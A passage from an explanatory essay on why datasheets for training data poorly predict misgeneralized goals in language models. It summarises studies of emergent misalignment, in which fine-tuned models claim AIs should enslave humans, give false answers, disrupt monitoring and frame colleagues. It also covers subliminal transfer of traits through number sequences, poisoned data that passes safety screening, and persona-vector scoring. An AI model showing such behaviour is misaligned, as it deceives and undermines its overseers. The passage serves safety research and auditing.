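The matrix S is a bigger problem because it describes the network rather than the data. Brown and Young could estimate it because they had chosen the ten colours and shapes and could train hundreds of agents. They used one type of network and one random seed for each training history. For a large language model, nobody has a complete list of the features that might become part of a goal, and developers can't train hundreds of full-size versions to measure how strongly each feature attracts the model.

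### When the content gives no warning

Language models can also learn things that have little to do with the subject of their training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without mentioning the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. Concept ablation fine-tuning is meant to prevent this effect, which is called emergent misalignment.

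The control experiment shows why a list of a dataset's contents is not enough to predict what a model will learn from it. The experiment kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. A model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. "Insecure code" would accurately describe both datasets, but they differed in whether writing the code was deceptive, and the model seems to have learned from that difference.

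Training on harmless data can also make a model misaligned. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on answers expressing unpopular aesthetic preferences. The model's average score across four measures of misalignment rose from 0.03 to 0.49. The measures were false answers, misaligned replies to open questions, attempts to disrupt monitoring, and willingness to frame a colleague. Someone reading a datasheet for this training data would be unlikely to expect that increase.

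As with the maze agents, the order of the training data mattered. Tagade and colleagues trained another model, Qwen2.5-32B, on risky financial advice, which made it misaligned. Further training on correct financial or medical advice brought it almost back to normal. When they trained it on the correct advice first, the risky advice made it more misaligned than training on the risky advice alone did.

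Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported a more extreme case in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing anything that was not a number in the right format, they used the sequences to train a "student", which started as a copy of the same model without the instruction. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. When the teacher was misaligned, the student gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open questions, even though the researchers had also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

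The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. The numbers therefore seem to contain no hidden meaning that a careful reader could have found. They reflect small peculiarities of the teacher's network, which affect only a network that started in nearly the same state. To predict the effect, a reader would need to know which model wrote the data and what that model was like. Documentation can record provenance, and the transparency index includes indicators for the sources of synthetic data and for the models a model is derived from.

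Later results make it harder to rely on reading the data. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026) that the harm a dataset does can depend on the data it is mixed with. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding a few security questions to datasheets, but a dataset's creators could answer them honestly without knowing that anything was wrong with the data.

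### Scoring data by their predicted effect

Another approach is to ask what the data would do to a particular model. Runjin Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. To find the vector for flattery, for example, they instructed a model to flatter in some conversations and not to in others, and subtracted the average activations in one set of answers from those in the other. They could then score a training dataset before using it:

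ΔP = average of [h(x, y) − h(x, y′)] · v

Here x is a prompt in the dataset, y is the dataset's answer, and y′ is the model's own answer to the same prompt. The function h gives the model's average activation over an answer, and v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1. If the dataset's answers average 1.8 along the flattery direction and the model's own answers average 0.6, then ΔP is 1.2. Because ΔP is positive, training on this data should make the model more flattering.

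Training on an answer y that flatters the user changes a model little if the model's own answer, y′, would have been just as flattering. A datasheet describes only y, so it cannot show how much the data would change a particular model's behaviour.

Chen and colleagues tested this on evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. The scores predicted which datasets would strengthen each trait, including datasets that were not about the trait. Even after a language model had removed the examples that openly displayed a trait from a large collection of real conversations, the method found others that strengthened it. Tagade and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who found that a single "toxic persona" direction could predict whether a fine-tuned model would show emergent misalignment.

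These methods share the weakness that someone has to name the trait first. People would readily think to check for "evil", but they might not think of a misgeneralized goal as bland as preferring the right-hand side of a level. A persona vector also summarises a general tendency, so a goal that appears only in some circumstances could leave the average almost unchanged. For example, in Tagade and colleagues' study, a GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code described itself normally until the researchers told it to answer as a string of Python code.

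Latent policy gradients don't require researchers to choose one suspected goal in advance, because they predict preferences between any two objects with the listed features. However, researchers must supply that list, and Brown and Young have so far tested the method only in mazes. Persona vectors work on real language models but score one trait at a time. Both methods predict by running or simulating a model, so even a complete description of the data would not be enough.

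### Documentation as a source of leads and as a record

Documentation is therefore poor at detecting misgeneralized goals, but it can help auditors decide what to test with the other tools. If a datasheet shows that the same five people graded every answer, an auditor can check whether the model has learned those people's opinions instead of the truth. If it shows that all the data came from weekdays, an auditor can test the model on weekend data. Each lead gives the auditor the specific variable that a paired-input test or a comparison between contexts requires. The auditor still has to decide which leads are worth testing, since a large dataset will have thousands of regularities and most will be harmless.

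Records are also useful after something has gone wrong. An investigator could use them to establish whether the developers knew that their evaluator could not measure sunshine, and whether they warned users. A company that had listed overcast regions as an unsuitable use would be judged differently from one that had said nothing. This kind of accountability is possible even if nobody predicted the goal, but it requires a record from the time.

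Predicting a model's goals from a record of its training data also requires the record to be true. Mitchell and colleagues accept that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and Gebru and colleagues note that a datasheet can expose its creators to legal risk, which gives them a reason to leave things out. Bengio and colleagues observe that most measures for managing AI risks remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions are starting to make some of them law. Outsiders can sometimes check a record by comparing versions of a model, which can reveal what a short stage of training was about. For the main body of a commercial model's training data, they mostly have to rely on what the company says.
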